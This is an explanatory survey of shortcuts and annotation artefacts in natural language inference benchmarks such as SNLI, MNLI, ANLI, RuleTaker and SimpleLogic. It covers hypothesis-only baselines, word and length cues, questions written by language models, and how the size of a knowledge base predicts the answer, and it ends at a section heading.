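# Shortcuts and Statistical Artefacts in Natural-Language Entailment Benchmarks, and How Dataset Balancing Controls Them

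## Entailment questions, their three answers and what a shortcut is

Natural language inference, also known as recognising textual entailment, is the task of judging whether one piece of text follows from another. A system receives a *context*, which can be anything from a single sentence to a list of facts and rules, and a *question*, which in this field is a statement. It must say whether the statement is true, false or unknown given the context. Researchers use large collections of these questions as benchmarks, at first mainly for language understanding and later also for logical reasoning. A high score is evidence of either ability only if the system had to use what the context says. In many collections, a program can score well using much simpler features, such as whether the question contains the word "not" or how many rules the context has.

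In some papers, the context is called the premise, theory or knowledge base, and the question is called the hypothesis, query or statement. The answers true, false and unknown correspond roughly to the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral.

### The three answers

A context *entails* a statement when the statement holds in every situation in which all the sentences of the context hold. Take a context of two facts and two rules:

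- Ada is careful.
- Ben is noisy.
- If someone is careful, then they are patient.
- If someone is patient, then they are not rude.

"Ada is patient" is true, because it follows from the first fact and the first rule. "Ada is rude" is false, because the context entails its negation. Ada is patient, so by the second rule she is not rude. "Ben is patient" is unknown, because all four sentences can be true whether or not Ben is patient.

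*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines three answers for a context S and a question H. The answer is true if S entails H (written S ⊨ H), false if S entails the negation of H (S ⊨ ¬H), and unknown if neither holds. This definition assumes that the context is consistent, because a contradictory context entails every statement and its negation, so "true" and "false" would both apply.

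"Ben is patient" counts as unknown under the *open-world assumption*, which leaves a statement undecided if the context neither proves nor refutes it. The *closed-world assumption* treats any statement that cannot be proved as false. Travellers make this second assumption when they conclude that a flight missing from the departure board is not leaving.

| Question | Open world | Closed world |
|---|---|---|
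| Ada is patient | true | true |
| Ada is not patient | false | false |
| Ada is rude | false | false |
| Ada is not rude | true | true |
| Ben is patient | unknown | false |
| Ben is not patient | unknown | true |

In the open-world column, adding "not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. The closed-world column has no unknown answer, and the example's second rule has no effect there, since "Ada is rude" would be false without it. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) therefore excluded negated facts and negative conclusions from the closed-world contexts in *ProofWriter* as redundant.

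A dataset builder can turn a true question into a false one by inserting a single negating word. This edit can't produce an unknown question, so the builder needs a separate procedure for those, and any difference between the procedures can leave a trace in the text.

Benchmarks in everyday language use a looser standard than logic does. Their labels record what a person would conclude using ordinary knowledge of the world. The right label can depend on whether two sentences describe the same event. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe one event, and are independent if they describe two.

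### Who writes the question and who fixes the answer

Bowman and colleagues dealt with the boat problem by tying both sentences to one scene. For their benchmark, SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus), they showed paid online workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions gave the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. The worker who wrote each new caption also set the pair's answer, and knew it before writing. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers also judged the answer, and the label that at least three of the five chose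 became final. It differed from the writer's own label in 6.8% of cases.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, the successor to SNLI. MNLI uses the same protocol but takes its contexts from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations and government reports. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) calls SNLI and MNLI "elicited" datasets because people wrote the questions on request for a given context. Both datasets are still used, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on them.

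ANLI (Adversarial NLI) adds a trained model that the question writers try to fool. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a context and a target answer. The writer composed questions until the model got one wrong or the writer ran out of tries (five in the first round of collection, ten in the two later ones). Two other people then checked the question against the target answer, and a third broke ties. The test sets contain only questions that passed this check and that the model had answered wrongly.

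In generated benchmarks, a program writes the questions and labels them. Most follow the model of RuleTaker, introduced in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020). Its generator randomly draws 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, then applies the rules until nothing new follows. It picks questions from the facts it derived and from facts it could not derive, and turns everything into English with fixed templates. The labels come from the derivation, so they don't depend on human judgement or world knowledge. RuleTaker uses the closed-world assumption and has equal numbers of true and false answers.

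ProofWriter is both a model and a revised version of the RuleTaker data. Tafjord and colleagues regenerated the contexts to remove some logical errors and added an open-world version that allows the answer "unknown". Later datasets simplified the logic or made it more complex. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces SimpleLogic, a problem set that uses only if-then rules over adjectives and in which "false" means only that no proof exists. *Transformer-based Language Models for Reasoning in the Description Logic ALCQ* (Poulis, Tsalapati and Koubarakis, 2024) introduces DELTA_D, a set of 384,000 open-world examples whose sentences contain nested conditions such as "at least three people that are smart or not orange".

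### The majority baseline

A model's accuracy has to be compared with the score a guesser would get without reading the questions. The *majority baseline* is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer. A program that prints "unknown" every time scores 33.3% on a test with true, false and unknown in equal parts, and 50% on a test where half the answers are unknown.

Real benchmarks differ in how evenly their answers are divided. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that always giving the most frequent label scores 34.3% on SNLI, close to the one third that an even split would give. When Bowman and colleagues merged false and unknown into a single "not entailed" label for one experiment, this baseline rose to 66% on the same corpus. Tafjord and colleagues describe the answers in their data as equally divided,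 but their deepest test set has about 2,000 questions at each of six proof depths and another 8,000 without a proof, so roughly 40% of the answers in the open-world version are unknown.

A model's score also depends on how the split of answers in the test matches the answers the model tends to give. Huang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 204 logic questions in a strict format without written-out reasoning. It answered "unknown" 75.5% of the time and scored 42.2%. Their tables imply that it was right on about 81% of the 69 questions whose correct answer was "unknown" and on about 22% of the others. At the same rates, it would score about 52% on a test where half the correct answers were "unknown", a gain of ten points with no improvement in reasoning.

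### Informative features, balance and artefacts

A *surface feature* is a property that one can read off an example without reasoning: a word, a length, a count of rules. Such a feature f is *informative* when, for some value v that it can take,

p(answer | f = v) ≠ p(answer).

Suppose a test has 300 questions, 100 for each answer, and the word "not" occurs in 90 of them. Of those 90, the answer is "false" for 60, "true" for 15 and "unknown" for 15. "False" is therefore the answer to two thirds of the questions with "not", compared with one third of all questions. A guesser who answers "false" whenever "not" appears and "true" otherwise gets 60 + 85 = 145 questions right, or 48.3%, without reading any of the contexts.

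A dataset is *balanced for f* when each answer is equally frequent at every value of f. With three answers, p(answer | f = v) is then 1/3 throughout. In the example, balance would require "not" to occur in 30 questions of each kind and be absent from the other 70, and the guesser's accuracy would fall to 33.3%. Balance is a slightly stricter condition than f carrying no information about the answer. If half the answers are "unknown" and the proportions are the same with and without "not", the word carries no information, but the guesser still gets 50% by always answering "unknown". A dataset balanced for one feature may still be unbalanced for another, or for two features in combination.

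Small departures from 1/3 arise by chance, so a rate alone does not settle whether a feature is informative. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard test for proportions,

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share of one answer among the n examples with the feature, and p₀ is the share expected under balance. For the 90 questions with "not", z is about 6.7, far beyond chance. Four false answers among six questions give the same two thirds but a z of only 1.7.

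An *artefact* is a link between a surface feature and the answer that comes from how the dataset was made. Gururangan and colleagues coined "annotation artifacts" for the patterns that crowd workers leave when they write questions as instructed. Gardner and colleagues apply the word more widely, to any feature whose rate departs from uniform by the test above. This wider usage does not distinguish links that come from how the dataset was made from some that come from logic. For example, more rules make more statements provable, whoever writes the generator. Zhang and colleagues use *statistical feature* for any statistic of an example that predicts its answer, whatever the origin.

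"Spurious correlation" is the most common phrase in this literature, but it has no settled meaning, as *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) points out. The word "not" is an example of the difficulty. Adding it to "Ada is patient" changes the answer from true to false, so the answer depends on it, even though its presence alone shouldn't determine the answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which matter to the label but not by themselves, are the more common kind in language tasks. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can correlate with the label even when changing it wouldn't change the label, and that a feature can affect the label without correlating with it. In the balanced version of the 300 questions, "not" affects the label without correlating with it.

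### Shortcuts, and three claims about them

A *shortcut* is a rule by which a model answers from surface features instead of from what the context implies, whereas an informative feature is a property of the data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance once the positions changed. Rules based on shape, position and the number of white pixels all fit the original data, so testing on pictures with the same arrangement could not distinguish them.

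People often confuse three claims about entailment benchmarks, each of which needs different evidence. The claims are that a feature predicts the answer, that a model uses the feature, and that the model cannot reason.

A claim that a feature predicts the answer is a claim about a dataset. Researchers can establish it by counting, by analysing the generator, or by using a *hypothesis-only classifier*, a model given the question but not the context. If such a classifier beats the majority baseline, as it does on SNLI and MNLI, the questions contain cues. But it is a different model from the one under evaluation, and Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, warn against treating its score as evidence about models given the whole input.

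Testing whether a model uses a feature requires changing the input or the training data and observing its answers. Elazar and colleagues kept each question but replaced its context with one from another random example, which makes the correct answer "unknown" in nearly every case. They then counted how often a model changed its earlier answer of "true" or "false". Deleting the context would not have worked, because a model may respond oddly to an input unlike its training data. Across ten datasets, how much models relied on part of the input depended mainly on the data.

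Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested the same point by hand in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples that a model with no access to the context, or one with no access to word order beyond short phrases, had answered correctly, and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. A RoBERTa model with access to the full input averaged 73% accuracy on 300 edited SNLI examples. The title slightly overstates the result, since accuracy fell to 42% where the edit changed the right answer from unknown to true.

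Finding that a model uses a shortcut does not prove that it cannot reason. Zhang and colleagues proved by construction that BERT, a language model from 2018, has parameter settings that solve every problem in SimpleLogic, but training did not find them. A BERT model trained on problems from one sampling procedure scored 95.5% on the deepest problems of the same kind and 57.3% on equally deep problems from another procedure, although the rules of logic were the same. The model had not learned to reason in this setting, but its architecture did not prevent it from doing so. High scores do not prove that a model can reason, either. Clark and colleagues, whose models reached 99% on RuleTaker, claimed only that the models reproduced the input-output behaviour of a formal reasoner, and left open whether the models were reasoning.

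## What classifiers learn when the premise is hidden

In 2018, three groups of researchers independently trained classifiers on natural language inference data after removing the premises. Without a premise, a hypothesis such as "Two women are swimming in a pool" has no correct label, so these classifiers should have scored no better than the majority baseline. Each group found datasets on which the classifiers scored far better.

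Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the test into four steps:

1. Choose the part of the input to keep, here the question.
2. Delete the rest from every example in the training set and the test set.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.

Any accuracy above the majority baseline, beyond what chance would produce, must come from links between questions and answers.

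Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test questions correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% for the genres that also appear in the training data and 52.3% for the others, with majority baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

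### Words and lengths that mark an answer

To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of each word and each answer. PMI compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, answer) = log [ p(word, answer) / (p(word) × p(answer)) ].

The pointwise mutual information between a word and an answer equals log [ p(answer | word) / p(answer) ]. It is zero when the word doesn't change the probability of the answer and positive when the word makes the answer more likely.

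*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) gives word counts for a sample of 133,629 SNLI questions. "Nobody" occurs 592 times, about 551 of them in questions whose answer is "false". Each answer makes up a third of the sample, so the PMI of "Nobody" and "false" is log(0.93 / 0.33), or about 1.03 with natural logarithms. "Motion" occurs only 32 times, 31 of them in questions whose answer is "true", and has a slightly higher PMI of 1.07, although it could help a guesser with very few questions. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word's count under each answer before calculating PMI. With this correction, "Nobody" has 651 of 892 occurrences under "false" and a PMI of 0.78, while "motion" has 131 of 332 under "true" and a PMI of only 0.17.

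The words that stood out fell into a clear pattern. The examples below come from SNLI, by way of Gururangan and colleagues' conference poster.

| Answer | Typical words | Context | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | animal, instrument, outdoors, at least, some | Some men and boys are playing frisbee in a grassy area. | People play frisbee outdoors. |
| Unknown | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | A group of female athletes are huddled together and excited. | They are huddled together because they are working together. |
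| False | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | Three dogs racing on racetrack. | Three cats race on a track. |

The classifier's 67% accuracy comes from many small cues, and no single word accounts for much of it. "Sleeping" is the most frequent of the strongly predictive words in Proebsting and Poliak's SNLI sample, but it occurs in only about 1.3% of the questions. When they limited a classifier to the ten most informative words, it barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

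Hypothesis length is another cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. Gururangan and colleagues found a weaker version of this tendency in MNLI, possibly because its premises come from more varied genres.

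### Why the instructions produce these patterns

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that SNLI's workers, who had to write a sentence to fit each label, used quick methods. They could write an entailed hypothesis by replacing a specific word in the caption with a general one or by deleting part of the caption. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word already appears in the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others. A neutral hypothesis needs a plausible detail that the caption leaves open, such as a reason, a purpose or an adjective, and added details make sentences longer. For a contradiction, workers could use "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity in a photograph, or "naked", which conflicts with any description of clothes. Cats are also common in contradictions, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs.

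*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* adds that the procedure neither guided workers towards less obvious sentences nor rewarded them for writing them. The worked example in the instructions may have made things worse. Its true caption replaces "two dogs" with "animals" and mentions the outdoors, its "might be true" caption adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"), and its false caption puts the pets on a couch. All of these became common patterns in the data.

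This explanation was a conjecture in 2018, because Gururangan and colleagues did not vary the instructions to see whether the patterns changed. Datasets built in other ways provide a partial check on it.

### Ten datasets compared

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* applied one neural classifier to ten datasets. Two, SNLI and MNLI, were "elicited". Five were "judged", meaning that a program produced or paired the sentences and people labelled them. The other three were "recast", meaning that they were converted automatically from data made for other language tasks. The scores are from the test sets, except for MNLI's, which are from the development set whose genres also appear in the training data.

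| Dataset | Origin | Examples | Majority baseline | Question only | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% | 34.7 |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% | 21.1 |
| MNLI | elicited | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% | 20.1 |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% | 6.5 |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% | 5.4 |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% | 3.6 |
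| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

The two elicited datasets rank at or near the top. MPE is a useful comparison for SNLI because both take their premises from captions in the same photo collection. MPE's hypotheses are simplified versions of existing captions and were not written to fit a label, and hardly any of their words are strongly tied to one. "Sitting", the most frequent word on MPE's list for contradiction, appears with that label only 51% of the time. This supports the idea that the writing task creates the cues more than the subject of the photographs does. But size is a confounding factor. MPE is one of four datasets without any gain, and these are also the four smallest, with at most 10,000 examples each, so the classifier had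 much less to learn from.

The cues in the recast datasets have other causes. SPR asks about properties of the participants in an event, such as whether someone was sentient. The classifier correctly answered "true" for "Mr. Falls" and "false" for "The campaign". Those answers reflect knowledge about people and campaigns and have little to do with how the data was written. FN+ replaces words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often break the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". In a hand-checked sample, 88% of the questions that the classifier correctly labelled as following from the context were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not following.

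### Leakage in later datasets

Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with a stronger classifier on ten datasets, including several newer ones, in *Examining Single Sentence Label Leakage in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. The classifier, in most cases RoBERTa-large, scored 71.6% on SNLI and about 60% on MNLI from the hypothesis alone. On OCNLI, a Chinese dataset, it scored 61.5%, almost 25 points above the majority baseline.

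ANLI, whose writers had to fool a trained model, leaked less, but a classifier that saw only its questions still scored 48.2%, 14.7 points over the baseline. CAugNLI, in which people edited existing examples to change the answer, was the least leaky of the newer datasets, with gains of 5.1 points from the question alone and 8.0 from the context alone. Two datasets specifically cleaned of such cues, one based on SNLI and one on MNLI, still gave gains of 29.8 and 20.9 points, respectively.

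Saxon and colleagues also tested whether the cues depend on particular English words. XNLI consists of MNLI-style test questions that people translated into other languages. A multilingual classifier trained only on English MNLI questions scored 55.0% on XNLI, 21.7 points above the baseline. It can't have learned the other languages' words for "nobody" or "because" from its training data, so at least part of the cue must lie in what people choose to write about rather than in their wording.

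Recent studies of the older datasets keep finding the same cues. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), ELECTRA-Small scores 61.6% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the words its hypothesis-only model most associated with contradiction. The model was also more confident about contradiction than about the other two labels.

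In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) restricted their classifier to six features of form, including the number of negations, the share of hedging words and the length. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The classifier reached 0.641 on MNLI, 0.591 on SNLI and less on ANLI. In the 2018 audits, by contrast, classifiers did better on SNLI than on MNLI. A likely reason for the difference is that many of SNLI's cues are content words, such as "sleeping", "cat" and "outdoors", which none of the six features can detect.

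### Questions written by language models

Dataset builders now often ask language models to write what crowd workers used to write. To test how this affects the cues, Proebsting and Poliak gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Each model wrote questions for about a third of the SNLI training contexts. Proebsting and Poliak then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the results and checked 300 answers per dataset by hand. The classifier scores are from their shorter, earlier paper, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024).

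| Writer of the questions | Word-count classifier | BERT | Answers the authors agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's answers were at least as reliable as the crowd workers', but its questions leaked the most about the correct answers because they were repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in its training questions, and judging by the counts for "swimming", the word appears in roughly a third of the false ones. A classifier using only ten words as features scored above 60% on each of the three model-written datasets.

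Like people, the models used general words such as "person" and "activity" in questions whose answer was "true", and added feelings, intentions or relationships when the answer was "unknown". A BERT classifier trained on SNLI questions scored 88% on GPT-4's questions, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. A classifier trained on GPT-4's questions scored 65% on SNLI. GPT-4 seems to have used many of the same methods as the crowd workers, but more consistently.

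Some of the giveaway words came from the example in the instructions. "There" marked true questions for Mistral and GPT-4, "catch" marked unknown ones for Llama, and "sitting" and "couch" marked false ones for Mistral. This fits the suspicion that the example also influenced the crowd workers. However, language models are known to copy from their prompts and may do so more than people. All three models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the output unfiltered, so the percentages may not hold for newer models or for datasets with quality control.

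Cues can be even stronger when a model writes only some of the answers. A model wrote the wrong answers in HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting invented answers. They average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the right ones. Namjoo and colleagues' six features separate the two with an AUC of 0.973.

### Whether full models use the cues

Gururangan and colleagues took their results as a sign that leading models were exploiting the cues. They divided each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText labelled correctly without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models trained on full examples scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI examples from genres seen in training, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. Researchers still used this easy/hard split in 2026.

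The drop is large, but the scores on hard questions suggest that the models did more than follow cues. FastText got all of these questions wrong by definition, so a model that only followed the same cues would have scored zero on them. The drop may also not come from cues alone. A question that says someone is asleep may be easier than average for a model that reads the context, because it plainly conflicts with a caption about running.

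Srikanth and Rudinger argue that a high hypothesis-only score is just a warning that full models might ignore the context. They compare a model to a person learning a task from examples that happen to allow cheating. Someone who sees only half of each example has to cheat, but someone who sees all of it may still learn the task properly.

Their edited contexts tested this. One SNLI question reads "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". It is false for the original context, in which she walks the ox through a green field, and true for the edited one, in which she rides it in the Sahara. When an edit turned a false question into a true one, RoBERTa gave the new answer 90% of the time. A classifier that saw the full text only as words and short phrases scored 16% on the edited SNLI examples, so the edits had not simply introduced new giveaway words. RoBERTa scored about 75% on 300 more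 examples from a related task, judging whether a new sentence makes a statement more or less likely. On some of these it kept the old answer with high confidence, which suggests that cues overrode the context in those cases.

Saxon and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion, that ordinary models "tend to cheat". They compared the words that most influenced a model that saw both sentences with those that most influenced a model that saw only one. The overlap tended to be greater in datasets with more leakage (a correlation of 0.57). This evidence is indirect, since a word like "sleeping" should matter both to a model that can compare it with the context and to one that can't. In ANLI's third round the two kinds of model had nearly the same accuracy, 49.8% and 48.1%, but were often right on different questions. On about 21% of the test questions, only the single-sentence model was right.

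Swapping the context, as Elazar and colleagues did, tests more directly whether a model uses it, and their results show that accuracy is a poor guide to this. As they added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy rose, but it became less likely to change its answer when the context changed.

This limits how the hypothesis-only score can be used as a baseline. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* proposes it as a replacement for the majority baseline, which is reasonable because a model that cannot beat 61.6% on SNLI has given no evidence of using the premise. The paper also attributes any performance between 33.3% and 61.6% to probable reliance on spurious correlations. That doesn't follow for a model that scores 89.4% with the full input, because it may answer many of the same questions correctly by comparing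 the two sentences.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

A hypothesis-only classifier's score is a lower limit on how much the hypotheses give away, because the classifier may miss clues that are there. DPR, for example, tests whether a system knows what a pronoun refers to. For the context "People raise dogs because they are obedient", one hypothesis is "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". The hypothesis repeats the whole context with the pronoun filled in, so a person could judge it without seeing the context. The classifier still scored 50%. On SICK, the 2018 classifier gained nothing over the majority baseline, but Saxon and colleagues' stronger one gained 4.0 points.

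A failure to beat chance is even less informative if the tester skips the training step. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29% for two versions of Google's Gemma model. Since random guessing would score 33.3%, it concludes that the data are robust against simple artefacts. But the models appear to have answered from instructions alone, without training on the benchmark's questions, so they had no chance to learn which words go with which answer. The scores are also F1 scores, which combine the share of an answer's examples that a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that answer. If they are averaged over the three answers in the usual way, a model that sensibly always answers "unknown" because it has no context would score only 16.7% on a test with equal numbers of each answer. Scores below 33.3% would then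 be expected whether or not the data contain cues.

Even a perfect hypothesis-only classifier would miss cues that lie elsewhere. Feng and colleagues made this point with two artificial versions of SNLI. In one, they copied each question three times and replaced the context with the name of a different answer each time. A model with access to the context can simply read off the answer, while a hypothesis-only classifier sees three identical questions with three different answers and can do no better than chance. A context-only classifier would catch this trick, so their second version hides the answer from both. It adds one code word to the context and another to the question:

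| | B in question | D in question | F in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in context** | true | unknown | false |
| **C in context** | false | true | unknown |
| **E in context** | unknown | false | true |

Each code word appears equally often with all three answers, so the dataset is balanced for each word individually, but the two code words together always determine the answer.

To see whether real data contain cues of this kind, Feng and colleagues gave a BERT classifier the SNLI question and only the last noun of the context. Its accuracy was 74.6%, up from 70.1% for the hypothesis-only version, which means it solved 15% of the questions that version got wrong. For example, given the noun "camera" and the question "The young boy is crying", the classifier correctly answered "false", apparently because people in training captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling at it. Feng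 and colleagues count the whole gain as artefact because a single noun looks useless to a person. That is probably too strict, since the noun can give a person some help too. In another of their examples, the noun is "train", from a caption about a toy train, and the question is whether a boy is playing with toys.

Contexts can also leak answers because of how dataset builders produce the unknown examples. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, studied this in fact verification, where a system decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They built several versions of SciFact, a set of scientific claims, that differed only in the evidence attached to the unknown examples. One used a fixed placeholder, another unrelated passages, and a third passages that share many words with the claim but do not settle it.

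A model trained on the placeholder version recognised placeholders perfectly. Qiu and colleagues then tested it on 54 examples whose evidence was related to the claim but, according to human checkers, insufficient. It recognised none of them as insufficient, and usually answered that the evidence supported the claim. Training on unrelated passages raised the share recognised to 22%, and training on closely matching passages raised it to 69%. The claims were the same in all versions, so a classifier that saw only the claims could not have detected the difference between versions.

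## Why the size and shape of a generated knowledge base predict the answer

When a program generates contexts and questions from fixed templates, a writer's habits can't affect the text. A careful designer can also give every *predicate* (a property such as "patient") the same chance of appearing anywhere. The answers are still partly predictable from the number of facts and rules and how they fit together, because these affect how much follows from them.

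### Larger contexts prove more

Entailment is *monotonic*, meaning that adding sentences to a context never invalidates a proof. In symbols, if S ⊨ H and S′ contains every sentence of S, then S′ ⊨ H. The extra sentences can only rule out situations, so a statement that was true in every situation the original context allowed is still true in all those that remain.

A small example with four predicates, A to D, shows how this becomes a cue. A is the only fact, and D is the question. Each rule has the form "X implies Y" for two different predicates, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible rules. A program picks some of them at random without repeats.

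| Number of rules | Possible sets of rules | Sets that prove D | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 66 | 13 | 19.7% |
| 3 | 220 | 75 | 34.1% |

Of the 12 possible rules, only "A implies D" proves D on its own. With two rules there are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 possible pairs, and 11 of them contain "A implies D". Two more pairs prove D in two steps: "A implies B" with "B implies D", and "A implies C" with "C implies D". D is therefore provable in 13 of 66 cases with two rules, compared with 1 of 12 with one rule, so the number of rules alone helps predict the answer.

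Extra facts have the same effect. If B is a fact as well as A, a single random rule proves D with probability 2/12 instead of 1/12. Longer rules have the opposite effect. If every rule needs two premises, there are still 12 possible rules, but only "A and B imply D" proves D, so the probability falls back to 1/12.

The argument assumes that the program chooses rules without regard to the answer and that the logic is monotonic. Closed-world negation violates the second assumption. For example, adding the fact "Ben is careful" to the earlier example about Ada and Ben changes the closed-world answer for "Ben is not patient" from true to false.

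For large random contexts without negation, Moore, Istrate and colleagues, in *A Continuous-Discontinuous Second-Order Transition in the Satisfiability of Random Horn-SAT Formulas*, derived how much a context proves. Let d₁ be the share of predicates that the context states as facts, and let dⱼ be the number of rules per predicate that have j − 1 premises. The share t of predicates that are facts or can be proved is the smallest positive solution of

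1 − t = (1 − d₁) · exp(−(d₂t + d₃t² + …)).

The left side is the share that stays unproved. A predicate stays unproved if it is not a fact and if every rule that concludes with it has at least one unproved premise. A rule with two premises fires with probability t², which is smaller than t, so long rules contribute less. Solving the equation for a few cases gives:

| Predicates stated as facts | Rules per predicate | Premises per rule | Share provable |
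|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 53% |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 83% |
| 10% | 2 | 2 | 13% |

The change can be abrupt. With three two-premise rules per predicate, the share of predicates that can be proved jumps from about 21% to about 93% as the share stated as facts passes 9.8%. The rise would be smoother in contexts with only a few dozen predicates.

### Measurements on SimpleLogic

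Zhang and colleagues measured these links in SimpleLogic. Each problem has 5 to 30 predicates, drawn from a list of 150 adjectives, and up to four times as many rules, each with one to three premises. In one problem, the facts are that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the question is whether she is dull. The proof uses three of several dozen rules: lonely people are tame, tame people are friendly, and friendly people are dull.

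Picking uniformly from all possible problems would be no use, because there are vastly more large problems than small ones. Over 99.99% of the sample would have 30 predicates and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other methods:

- *Rules first* ("Rule-Priority" in the paper). The program draws the numbers of predicates, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, and picks a random question. It then applies the rules to find the answer.
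- *Labels first* ("Label-Priority"). The program arranges the predicates in levels and marks each one true or false at random. It gives each predicate above the first level a rule whose premises come from the level below and have the same mark. It then adds random rules, rejecting any that would derive a false predicate from true ones. The true predicates in the first level become the facts.

In the rules-first data, 49.9% of questions are provable when the context has 38 rules and 92.7% when it has 80. Always answering "true" on 80-rule problems therefore gives over 90% accuracy. The number of facts is also a strong cue, since 90.8% of questions are provable in contexts with exactly 15 facts.

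Zhang and colleagues also defined a less obvious feature, the *branching factor*:

branching factor = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules).

The length of a rule is the number of predicates in it, including its conclusion, and a fact counts as a rule of length one. The branching factor is the average length of the facts and rules. For example, if the facts are B and C, and the rules are "A and B imply D", "B implies E" and "B and C imply F", the branching factor is (2 + 3 + 2 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 2. Rules with many premises are harder to trigger, so a high branching factor should mean fewer provable questions, as it does in the rules-first data.

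The branching factor also reflects the number of facts and rules in a problem. Adding facts lowers it towards 1 and makes more questions provable, which strengthens the pattern. Adding rules of average length raises it towards 3 and makes more questions provable, which weakens the pattern. Combining features makes the answer even easier to guess. Among problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and a branching factor between 2.65 and 2.75, 99.1% of questions are provable, which is one reason removing several features at once takes so many resources.

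### Why the links change with the sampling method

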